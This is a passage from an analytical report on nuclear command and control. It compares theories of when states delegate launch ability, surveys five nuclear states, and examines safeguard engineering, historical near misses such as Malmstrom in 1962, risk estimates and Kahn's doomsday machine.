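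Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested Feaver's predictions on India and Pakistan, which both became open nuclear powers in 1998. He concluded that trust had the opposite effect from the one Feaver expected. Indian civilians control the weapons tightly even though the country has never had a coup, while control seemed much looser in Pakistan, which has had several. He thought urgency explained little of the difference, because the two countries share a border and each has a stronger rival. India's is China, which far outranked it on an index combining population, military strength, energy use and steel production.

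India's military has very little autonomy, unlike the trusted military that Feaver describes. Soon after independence, India's civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief and put a defence ministry between themselves and the officers. For decades they also refused to appoint a single head of the armed forces because they feared a unified military. This looks more like distrust, which Feaver thought would produce assertive control.

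India and Pakistan also differ more in urgency than the index suggests. A shared border is more dangerous for the country with the smaller army, and mountains limit the routes by which China could invade India. Arceneaux (2021) himself concluded in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that neither China nor Pakistan threatens India's existence with conventional forces. India therefore has less need than Pakistan to respond quickly, as Feaver would have predicted.

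### When leaders hand over the ability

Narang has a more basic objection to sorting states into assertive and delegative. Because a pilot, missile crew or submarine crew has to deliver the weapon, every state must at some point hand over the ability to use it, and states differ in when they do so. Narang and Arceneaux both classify states by this physical ability rather than by legal authority, because a crew's ability determines what could happen if it disobeyed or lost contact.

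Narang distinguishes four times at which leaders might hand over the ability to use nuclear weapons. Some do so in peacetime, either because they trust their safeguards or because they fear their communications would not survive the first attack. Others wait until early in a crisis. A third group would do so in the middle of a war, to frighten a powerful friend into helping. Israel reportedly prepared its nuclear delivery systems during the 1973 war so that the United States would notice and send supplies, though Narang doubts that its leaders gave up control of any weapon. The remaining states wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack.

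He expects a state's strategy to determine when it delegates control of its nuclear weapons. A state that threatens to stop an invasion with nuclear weapons must have them ready on the battlefield, so it has to delegate early, while a state that promises only to retaliate for a nuclear attack can wait.

Arceneaux's dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), has a similar scheme with three types, which differ in when a state hands over the ability to use nuclear weapons. Delegative states do so in peacetime, conditional states early in a crisis, and assertive states late in one. As evidence, he looks at who controls nuclear operations, whether the warheads are on their missiles, and whether locks prevent their use.

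He then tries to settle the conflict between Feaver's conditions by taking them in a fixed order. He first asks whether a stronger enemy is nearby and could invade by land, then whether the regime faces threats at home such as coups or rebellion. The military's independence matters only if both answers are no.

| Stronger enemy nearby | Threats to the regime at home | Military's independence | Predicted type |
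|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not matter | Delegative |
| Yes | Yes | Does not matter | Conditional |
| No | Yes | Does not matter | Assertive |
| No | No | High | Delegative |
| No | No | Low | Assertive |

During the Cold War, France gave its First Army short-range nuclear weapons and the ability to use them, so that Soviet forces could not count on winning even a limited conventional battle.

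Arceneaux reports that his theory fits nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea, where the data are poor. But he coded the cases himself and already knew a good deal about them, and fitting known cases is much easier than forecasting new ones. With only ten cases, judging one or two countries differently would noticeably change the score.

### Britain

All of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on submarines, and a crew on patrol has everything it needs on board to launch them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023), the United States tried to share PAL technology with Britain, but the British preferred to rely on their officers' professionalism. Arceneaux cites a 2007 Ministry of Defence statement, which is official and unusually clear evidence on this point.

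The crew of a British missile submarine can launch throughout a patrol but needs authorization from the prime minister. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the four submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

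Britain's letters of last resort serve much the same purpose as Eisenhower's secret instructions, but their existence is public. An enemy planning to kill the prime minister must consider that the letters may order retaliation. Even a letter that forbids retaliation helps to deter an attack, as long as its contents stay secret.

The arrangement meets the "always" requirement very well, since no code has to reach a submarine after an attack. It relies on the crew to meet the "never" requirement. If the commander mistook a radio failure for the destruction of the country, and the letter told him to retaliate, a disciplined crew following genuine orders would use nuclear weapons by mistake.

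In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. The United States would keep custody of the bombs, so the purchase does not change the arrangements for Britain's own weapons.

Both theories clearly predict that Britain would delegate control to its military. Feaver would expect this because the military was strong and stayed out of politics. Arceneaux's questions lead to the same answer, whether or not the Soviet Union counts as a nearby enemy, because the British regime was secure at home and its armed forces had considerable independence.

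### India

India's draft nuclear doctrine of 1999 called for tight control and for release of the weapons only "at the highest political level". Only the prime minister, or a designated successor if the prime minister dies, can order their use. Arceneaux describes four steps towards readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, mating them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office has to authorise each one.

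India also kept its weapons disassembled until at least the mid-2000s. The Department of Atomic Energy held the nuclear cores, a defence research agency held the detonators and other parts, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. One analyst called this separation a "super-PAL". A rogue officer would have had to steal parts from both civilian agencies to build a working weapon. The separation would also have delayed an authorised strike, because the armed forces would have had to wait for both agencies to deliver their parts.

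India's civilian leaders were protecting themselves against their own military as well as against accidents. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux they feared that access to the weapons would give officers too much power at home. Until the early 1990s, even the air force, which would have had to drop the bombs, took little part in preparing them.

Newer weapons make this separation harder to maintain. India is introducing missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads already attached, and its submarines use only these. A submarine cannot collect its warheads from a civilian depot during a war. India commissioned its second nuclear-powered missile submarine in August 2024, so the problem affects a growing part of its force.

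Retired Indian officials told Arceneaux that codes and procedures would preserve civilian control at sea. His interviews suggest that India has an equivalent of the PAL, which requires someone to enter a code shortly before use. Narang is less sure about civilian control at sea, and thinks India may keep its land-based missiles under central control until late in a war but give submarine crews the ability to launch as soon as they leave port.

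They could both be right about the hardware and still disagree about control, which depends on where the code is kept. If the crew has to receive it from shore, India's control remains assertive, but a submarine that loses contact cannot retaliate. If the code is in a safe on board that the crew can open, the submarine is in much the same position as a British one. No public document establishes which arrangement India uses. The officials' assurances are useful evidence of what India intends, but the officials had good reason to describe the system as safe.

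### Pakistan

Pakistan fears that India's larger army could overrun it, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons first to stop an invasion. Its short-range Nasr missile is meant to strike Indian forces on the battlefield. In peacetime, by most accounts, Pakistan keeps its warheads and missiles apart under central control. It has little need to keep them assembled because an unprovoked Indian attack is very unlikely, and separate storage makes the weapons harder for extremists to steal or insiders to misuse.

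Narang expects this to change quickly if the Indian Army mobilises. Pakistan would put warheads on the Nasr missiles and send them towards the front. Once there, they might have few or no locks, though crews would still formally need an order from the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the arsenal. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that this part of the force must be usable even if communications fail.

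Pakistan would then have one nuclear "redline" for each brigadier with a missile battery. Narang uses ten as an illustration. If each of ten brigadiers had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the country was about to fall, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. If they had all heard the same false report, their errors would tend to coincide, and several might fire at once.

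Pakistan also turned down American locks because its officials suspected that the United States would hide something in them that could disable the weapons. Arceneaux reports that Pakistan built its own equivalent, which crews may be able to bypass in a crisis. A lock like that helps against theft in peacetime but gives little protection once the weapons are in the field.

In 2015 Arceneaux classified Pakistan as delegative, relying partly on reports that field commanders received launch authority during crises. By 2019 he had introduced the conditional category, and he later moved Pakistan into it. The new classification fits the peacetime evidence better, but almost nothing is public about what would happen in a crisis. Pakistani officials also have reasons to exaggerate both delegation and central control. They want India to believe that an invasion would put nuclear weapons in the hands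 of frightened field commanders, and the United States to believe that the weapons are secure.

India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases during four days of fighting in May 2025. India did not send an army across the border, so the trigger Narang identified for early delegation never occurred. The episode suggests that serious fighting can end without an invasion, but it is weak evidence of what Pakistan would do if invaded.

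The army's influence at the top has since grown. Pakistani rules had allowed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee to replace the prime minister as head of the National Command Authority if civilian leaders were "incapacitated or compromised". A constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished the chairman's post and made the army chief head of all the armed forces. It also provided for a commander of the strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. This concentrates authority among generals at the centre, but does not show when they would give brigadiers the ability to fire.

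### China

China has traditionally waited longer than any other nuclear state to give missile crews usable weapons. Narang describes a central depot that supplied warheads to smaller stores near the missile bases. The chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, had to approve every increase in readiness. Missile units practised attaching and launching warheads in the conditions expected after a nuclear attack, which suggests they did not expect to receive warheads before an attack.

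In China, Arceneaux reports, a political commissar from the party supervises the warhead stores and releases warheads only on orders from the top leadership. He thinks coded locks probably exist as well. This evidence comes mainly from foreign scholars and analysts who study Chinese military writing and organisation. It describes routine practice well but cannot show how the system would perform in a war.

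Late delegation suits China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which requires retaliation to be likely but not immediate. Units without warheads also cannot launch by mistake. But late delegation increases the risk that an attack would cut the leaders off from the depots, leaving the missiles without warheads.

China has been moving away from this arrangement. In 2021 analysts found large new fields of missile silos in satellite images. SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. A missile can sit in a silo without a warhead, so these missiles may not have been ready to fire.

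The Pentagon also reports that China is working towards launching on warning, or firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Crews cannot do this if they first have to fetch warheads from a depot. Locks could still keep the final decision in Beijing, so China might remain assertive in Arceneaux's terms while giving up its strongest physical safeguard. The risk of mistaken use would rise even if officers gained no new freedom, because leaders would have to act on warnings that might be false.

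Submarines make the change harder for China to avoid, because a Chinese missile submarine would probably leave port with warheads attached to its missiles, as a British one does. Narang suggests that China could reduce the risk by keeping its noisy submarines in protected waters and sending them out only late in a conflict.

### North Korea

North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike under a plan decided in advance. The law thus concentrates control in one man while warning adversaries that killing him would not prevent retaliation.

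Under the law, "automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the missiles, as some accounts say of Russia's Perimeter system, or that officers would have orders to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. The second arrangement would be predelegation, and a person would still decide whether the condition had been met. In either case, someone or something outside Kim's immediate control would need the ability to launch.

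Narang had anticipated such a policy three years earlier. He argued that it would be rational for Kim to plan for rapid delegation or a "dead hand", since American forces might cut his communications almost immediately. He also mentioned rumours that North Korea had once relied on its mobile phone network to command its nuclear forces.

In early 2023, Arceneaux judged that North Korea probably had conditional control. A party commission seemed to hold the warheads in peacetime, and he knew of no evidence that they had locks. But he inferred early delegation largely from North Korea's fear of invasion and its talk of striking first. His theory also predicts conditional control from the presence of a stronger nearby enemy, so the case supports it much less than an independent observation would.

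The law is public, so it can deter an enemy. But conventional strikes on radars or communications could count as endangering the command system, even if the attacker never meant to kill Kim. If American forces saw North Korea mounting warheads in response to an exercise, they might think it was preparing to attack and decide to strike first. Arceneaux considers this the central danger of conditional control, since a defensive step looks much like the start of an offensive.

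### How well the predictions fit

Feaver's framework does better on these five countries than Arceneaux's 2015 test suggested, if one reads Feaver's conditions as he defined them. The evidence supports its clear predictions for Britain and, at least for traditional land-based forces, for India and China. The framework makes no clear prediction for Pakistan and North Korea, where fear of attack favours delegation and fear of domestic enemies favours central control.

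| State | Feaver's conditions point to | Arceneaux's classification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Delegative | Delegative | Strong; official statement on locks |
| India | Assertive | Assertive | Fairly good on land; weak for submarines |
| Pakistan | Both | Conditional | Fair for peacetime; weak for a crisis |
| China | Assertive | Assertive | Fairly good for past practice; now changing |
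| North Korea | Both | Conditional | Weak; mostly official declarations and inference |

The frameworks based on timing predict the cases better because they yield a prediction even where Feaver's conditions conflict. A regime that fears both invasion and a coup can keep the weapons under central control in peacetime and hand them over when invasion seems close. Arceneaux's framework is more useful for prediction than Narang's because it starts from conditions outsiders can observe, such as geography and the history of coups. Narang's starts from a state's nuclear strategy, which outsiders often have to infer from the same deployments they are trying to explain.

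The advantage of Arceneaux's theory over Feaver's depends on Pakistan and North Korea, the two countries where the evidence is poorest. Nobody outside them has seen either government give field commanders usable weapons in a crisis. If both were found to keep control until late in a war, their cases would no longer set Arceneaux's theory apart from Feaver's.

Narang is more convincing about differences within a country. A single label for India or China hides the difference between a missile whose warhead is in a depot and a submarine that has to carry its warheads to sea. As these states put more of their weapons in canisters, silos and submarines, outsiders will learn less about who can fire them from whether the warheads are kept apart from the missiles. Where the codes are kept will matter more, and governments can hide that much more easily than a field of silos.

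## Can better design satisfy both demands?

Nuclear states have mostly managed the conflict between "always" and "never" by deciding who holds usable weapons and when. Optimists believe that better design can make the conflict much smaller. A government needs to fire quickly only if waiting might leave it unable to fire at all. If its missiles are on submarines that no enemy can find, and reliable links connect them to several prepared leaders, it can keep the weapons locked, wait to see whether a warning is false, and still retaliate a day later. Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that states with vulnerable command systems, by contrast, may take risky steps in a crisis to protect their arsenals. Spending on survivable forces would therefore help meet both demands. Good engineering can also help meet both, as weak links and coded locks have shown.

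### Two votes out of three

Compared with a single channel, three barriers in series make wrongful release very rare but block a genuine order more often, and three parallel channels do the reverse. Engineers can reduce both kinds of failure below the single-channel level by requiring any two of three channels to agree.

Suppose, as before, that each channel responds to a genuine order with probability 0.99 and to a false one with probability 0.01, and that the channels are independent. A genuine order gets through if all three channels respond (probability 0.99³, or about 0.9703) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 0.0294), for a total probability of about 0.9997. A false order gets through with probability 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.0003. The voting system therefore makes each kind of mistake about once in 3,400 times, compared with once in 100 for a single channel.

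This advantage shrinks under attack. If damage cuts each channel's chance of passing a genuine order to 0.70, the two-of-three vote passes it with probability 0.78, compared with 0.97 for three parallel channels. Below 0.50, the vote does worse than a single channel. At 0.30, for example, it passes the order with probability 0.22. An enemy planning a decapitation strike would try to do at least that much damage.

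### When the channels fail together

The gain from voting depends on the three channels failing independently. Each channel might still fail once in 100 times, but voting can't correct failures with a shared cause, such as a software fault or a stolen code, that disables all three or makes them all give the wrong result.

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over one channel |
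|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 34 times |
| 10 per cent | 0.0012 | 8 times |
| Half | 0.0051 | 2 times |
| All | 0.0100 | None |

Adding channels does not solve the problem. If 10 per cent of failures affect every channel at once, a hundred channels would still fail together once in 1,000 times. The device that counts the votes is also a single point of failure. If it failed once in 100 times, the system would be slightly less reliable than a single channel without it.

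*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate between the political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz, gives a real example. On 28 October 1962, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. Any number of officers could have checked the radar data and seen the same simulated missile. The staff discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred. That evidence was independent of the radar, but it would have come too late for a commander who meant to launch before the missile landed.

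### Sagan's case against redundancy

Sagan argued in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* that organisations cannot completely solve such problems through engineering. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. Nuclear command systems are necessarily complex, and their designers couple them tightly so that retaliation will be prompt.

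Sagan added politics to this theory. A missile wing or a bomber command has its own interests, such as a larger budget, more autonomy or a good inspection record, which can conflict with safety. Leaders who can blame an accident on a junior operator avoid both responsibility and the expense of changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report their mistakes. *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract, summarises the argument: extra safety devices often create hidden common failures, tightly coupled systems fail in quick succession, and parochial interests limit learning.

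The early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, shows how an extra safeguard can create a new danger. The Strategic Air Command planned to launch its bombers on warning of a missile attack. But if the radar link went dead, nobody would know whether the equipment had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The air-defence command therefore installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base.

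The B-52 carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to the airborne alert force. If it had crashed and a bomb had detonated, the explosion could have silenced the radar, set off the sensors and destroyed the aircraft together. All three sources would then have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters had imagined this. The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was flying this mission. Its bombs produced no nuclear explosion, but even after the crash the command planned to send armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

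An unarmed aircraft could have watched the base without this danger, so the mistake was using an armed one, not redundancy itself. This supports the optimists only if organisations notice such mistakes in time, which the Strategic Air Command failed to do.

Sagan later applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. More guards might reduce security if one insider can defeat the whole system, if each guard relies on the others to be alert, or if managers feel safe enough to take new risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site as it added guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. The simulation shows that these mechanisms can reduce security, but not how often they do. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument shows only that managers must think carefully about the number of guards, and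 that adding more might still bring a substantial benefit. The table above supports Bunn's point, since voting still halves the failures when half of them have a common cause.

Researchers of "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, attribute these organisations' long safety records to redundancy, practice and a strong safety culture. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that these researchers' conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Nuclear command also gets less real practice, because missile crews have never launched a nuclear attack, whereas air traffic controllers handle real aircraft every day.

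Sagan did not blame incompetence, and *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the American armed forces had performed with less success than the public believed but with "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

### Malmstrom, October 1962

When the Cuban missile crisis began, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was about to receive the first Minuteman missiles. Ten missiles, known as Alpha flight, were in their silos, but the contractors had not finished testing them. Hallsell (2022), the official historian of Malmstrom's missile wing, writes in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that nobody was entirely sure the new system would work.

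The Minuteman's designers required launch commands from two separate underground control centres so that no single crew could launch, but the wing had only one working centre. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles anyway. According to *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021), airmen wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the finished centre, where a double crew could launch by turning four keys at the same time. The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October, and all ten were ready five days later.

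The Strategic Air Command did worry about an accidental launch. It asked for an immediate technical evaluation. The missiles passed, but the command still had the heavy silo lids locked by hand and disconnected from the explosive charges that would blow them open. A missile that fired by accident would then have exploded in its silo. After a genuine order, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges and drive away before the launch. The command had accepted this delay even though it had bypassed an earlier safeguard to make the missiles usable.

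Sagan's account is much harsher. He writes that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own, in serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. He adds that someone altered the evidence in a later investigation so that higher authorities would not find out. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, published in *The Independent*, repeats these claims but takes them from Sagan, so it does not corroborate them.

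Both accounts agree that a single site gained an ability the design had reserved for two. Hallsell does not mention altered evidence and presents the episode as an achievement. If Power gave the order, the officers were not acting entirely on their own, though the order does not show whether he or anyone in Washington knew how they had carried it out. Sagan's word "immediately" is also doubtful, because the lids were locked and a launch crew could not have got a missile out of its silo without help. Hallsell does not say how long the lids stayed disconnected.

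The double crew kept the number of keys but lost the independence of the two centres. Four officers in one room would hear the same garbled message and could talk each other into the same mistake, and one armed officer could threaten the other three, whereas a second crew miles away could have refused. The Minuteman also did not yet have a coded lock to prevent a launch.

Andrus later said being 99 per cent sure of avoiding an inadvertent launch was not good enough when a mistake could start a world war. He also said his years in the Strategic Air Command had convinced him that professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system. He meant this as praise for his men, but the system they had outsmarted included the safeguards.

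The missile itself was also a concern. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 Minuteman crew manual about a fault alarm. When the alarm appeared, about half the conditions for launch had been satisfied, and one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The crew could prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes by calibrating the missile. After that, according to Blair, the only remedy was to park a truck in neutral on the silo lid, in the hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

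Sagan reports that the military did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents of October 1962, and that commanders repeated many of the same dangerous operations during the alert of October 1973. Engineers learned more from accidents such as Goldsboro, but they took decades to apply the lessons to the whole stockpile.

### Waltz, Seng and Feaver

Waltz thought that fears about accidents were exaggerated. He argued that nuclear states will take good care of their weapons because they have every reason to, since a country whose warhead struck another by accident would risk retaliation. The superpowers kept control of their early weapons even though the weapons were crude and relations between the two countries were at their worst. Waltz saw no reason for new nuclear states to do worse.

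His view of deterrence also makes the dilemma easier to manage. Like Brodie and Blackett, he believed that even a possibility of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack. If so, a state could keep a few weapons hidden and unassembled, and concentrate on preventing accidental or unauthorized use.

The United States and the Soviet Union instead built huge forces and kept many weapons ready to launch within minutes. Even if Waltz is right about how little deterrence requires, he could be wrong about what military organisations will build. Sagan's main objection is that the units within a state do not automatically share the interests of the state as a whole.

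The same objection applies to the optimists' hope for survivable forces. In 1956 General LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's weapons, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. The Air Force funded it adequately only after the Killian panel recommended it as a national priority and civilian officials threatened to create a separate agency.

Missile submarines should have been the safest weapons of all, but the Soviet Navy sent many unencrypted messages to its submarines' Pacific base through an undersea cable. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor because of the cable. The American submarine *Halibut* found the cable and tapped it in the early 1970s. Sagan writes that the United States could then keep an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine on patrol in the Pacific. Soviet commanders believed their force was secure until a spy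 told them about the tap. That belief might have made them patient in a crisis, as the optimists would hope, but in a war they might have lost many of those submarines before they could retaliate.

New nuclear states may also have less money for safety. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that an Iraqi bomb design had so much uranium in its core that the weapon would have been close to going off even on a workbench.

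Jordan Seng defended a version of Waltz's optimism in a 1997 article, *Less is More*, arguing that small nuclear states have advantages in command and control. A few weapons need few custodians, whom leaders can choose and supervise closely. A state that relies on hiding its weapons also has less need to fire quickly or to give field commanders authority in advance.

Feaver answered the optimists the same year in *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation*. He examined their logic and evidence and concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons was still dangerous. His earlier work on new nuclear states suggests where Seng's argument is weakest. A small arsenal is easy to control but easier to destroy than a large one. Leaders who fear that an enemy has found the hiding places have a strong reason to disperse the weapons and delegate their use, and they would do so in a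 crisis.

Sagan agrees with Seng more than the debate suggests, since both think that simplicity makes weapons safer. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan advises the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very small arsenals and warheads kept apart from their missiles and under civilian control. He and Seng differ over whether states will keep their arsenals simple, and the newer forces of India, China and Pakistan mostly support Sagan's doubts.

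### Do institutions favour "always"?

Blair's allegation that the Minuteman locks were set to eight zeros bears on whether military organisations prefer readiness to restraint. In 2015 he published much better evidence than his own memory, quoting the Minuteman technical manual in force in June 1973, according to which the code switches would "under normal conditions" stand at 00000000. The launch checklist required a crew member to turn the enable switch but included no step for entering a code.

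Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing its enabling code. Crews would instead receive the code in the launch order. If Blair's quotations are accurate, crews before 1977 already had what they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the Air Force meant by its denial.

The command introduced the new lock because of a plan to save money, after years in which concern about unauthorised launch had not been enough to bring about a real one. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. That broke the two-person rule, and the lock compensated for it.

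The US Strategic Command instruction that Hayes obtained shows the effort that goes into measuring "always" today. Flight tests should begin, if feasible, with a practice launch order, and the armed services report each year on how reliably crews receive and carry out orders within the time limit. Hayes shows with an invented example what planners miss by leaving this reliability out of their calculations. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time but its crew receives and carries out an order only 85 per cent of the time, the chance of success is 76.5 per cent.

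Under this scheme, a crew that hesitates over a genuine order lowers the score. Hayes describes no equivalent score for crews that correctly reject a false or improper order, and the planners assume the order was valid when they calculate whether a weapon will arrive.

This is only modest evidence of bias, since the instruction is meant to measure whether weapons will work. Other programmes deal with safety, and some of their results are secret. The Air Force also records safety failures, and Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents with its nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from mechanical faults to deliberate breaches of the rules. But exercises always reveal a slow crew, while a shortcut that weakens "never" may go unnoticed for years unless someone reports it. Commanders therefore get regular, numerical feedback about readiness but patchier feedback about restraint.

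High scores do not guarantee that the weapons will work in a war. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe wartime communications, because links would fail, recover and fail again as an attack went on. Hayes adds that crews would have to improvise, and that exercises cannot test this realistically without undermining the procedures that authenticate orders.

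The evidence for a bias towards "always" is strong for the Strategic Air Command in the 1960s and 1970s but weaker for the present. Much of the pressure for safeguards came from outside the operational commands. Congress pressed for locks, Sandia's engineers for safer bombs, and civilian leaders for an end to airborne alert.

### Eighty-one years without a detonation

No nuclear weapon is known to have detonated by accident or without authorisation since 1945. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

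Suppose the chance of such a detonation were the same every year, and call it *p*. The probability of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5 per cent, which is about 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one detonation in the next ten years would be about 31 per cent.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a detonation |
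|---|---|
| 3.6 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent |

Given the record, a yearly risk well above 3.6 per cent is hard to believe, but the record is weak evidence for choosing between smaller figures. It would be only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Showing by experience alone that the risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a detonation.

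The yearly risk has also changed over time. Bombers no longer fly on airborne alert, arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s, and weapons are better engineered, so the present risk of an accident is probably lower than the average since 1945. Unfamiliar dangers, such as attacks on computer networks, may raise the risk, and the early decades provide no evidence about them.

Near misses provide more information. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett counts thirteen well-documented contexts in which accidental or unauthorised use nearly happened. His definition is broad and includes false alarms that reached senior leaders, so some of the cases involve mistaken use, in this report's terms. He expects the true number to be higher because organisations have strong reasons to hide such events and because sometimes nobody involved noticed them.

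How much thirteen near misses matter depends on how close each came to a nuclear detonation. If each had one chance in 100 of ending in one, the combined chance was about 12 per cent. If each had one chance in ten, it was about 75 per cent, and the world has been lucky. An optimist can reply that the safeguards worked thirteen times. To settle the matter, each case must be studied closely to see whether a safeguard or luck stopped the sequence. At Goldsboro a single switch prevented a detonation, which can be read as a sign that the safeguards worked or that luck played a large part.

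Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes a similar point about war. He thinks alarm about nuclear weapons has often been excessive, but concludes that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once. This is true of the stakes, but it also means that no number of years without a catastrophe could completely refute Sagan.

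### How much certainty is worth having

An illustrative calculation shows when more certain retaliation does more harm than good. Let *x* be the chance that retaliation fails after an attack. Suppose an enemy sure of escaping retaliation would have a 1 per cent chance of attacking each year, and that this chance falls in proportion to *x*. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in *x* requires more alert forces and fewer checks, which make accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use ten times as likely. If the yearly probability of such use is one in a million divided by *x*, the total yearly risk is 0.01*x* + 0.000001/*x*.

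| Chance that retaliation works | Enemy attacks per million years | Wrongful uses per million years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 2 | 5,002 |
| 90 per cent | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The total number of attacks and wrongful uses is lowest when retaliation works 99 per cent of the time. Raising that rate from 90 to 99 per cent prevents 900 attacks and causes 90 more wrongful uses, but raising it further to 99.9 per cent prevents only 90 attacks and causes 900 more wrongful uses. This assumes that an attack and a wrongful use are equally bad. If an attack were four times as bad, the best rate would be 99.5 per cent.

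The answer also depends on how hostile the enemy is. If an enemy that did not fear retaliation had a 0.01 per cent chance of attacking each year, instead of 1 per cent, the best figure would fall to 90 per cent. If Waltz is right that a modest chance of retaliation deters almost as well as a certain one, the second column stops falling early, and further readiness adds only wrongful uses.

Better design can satisfy both demands better than before. If engineers made wrongful use a hundred times less likely at every level of readiness, the best choice would be for retaliation to work 99.9 per cent of the time, with ten attacks and ten wrongful uses per million years. But commanders might instead use the whole improvement to increase readiness, until wrongful use was as likely as it had been at the old optimum. Retaliation would then work 99.99 per cent of the time, and the total would be 101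 disasters per million years instead of 20. Sagan feared this kind of response to American help with safety devices for new nuclear states, which he thought could backfire badly if it persuaded them that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

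## How does an automatic or semi-automatic retaliation system work?

An automatic retaliation system launches nuclear weapons when its equipment detects a preset pattern of events, such as nuclear explosions followed by a loss of contact with the capital. A semi-automatic system works the same way but leaves a final step to a person. Both systems, like advance authority for commanders, are meant to allow retaliation after decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

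### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a computer linked to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, it would set off the device, and the Soviet Union would know this in advance.

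Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine did well on most of these criteria, but nobody could control it. He rejected it because deterrence might still fail, and the machine would then kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He found that almost everyone else rejected it too, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about maximizing deterrence.

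The thought experiment shows that certain retaliation can't be the only aim of nuclear policy, since anyone who believed it was should want the machine. Kahn also applied it to real arsenals, asking how many lives it would be acceptable to risk to prevent a surprise attack if three billion was too many.

### Why Soviet leaders wanted a backup

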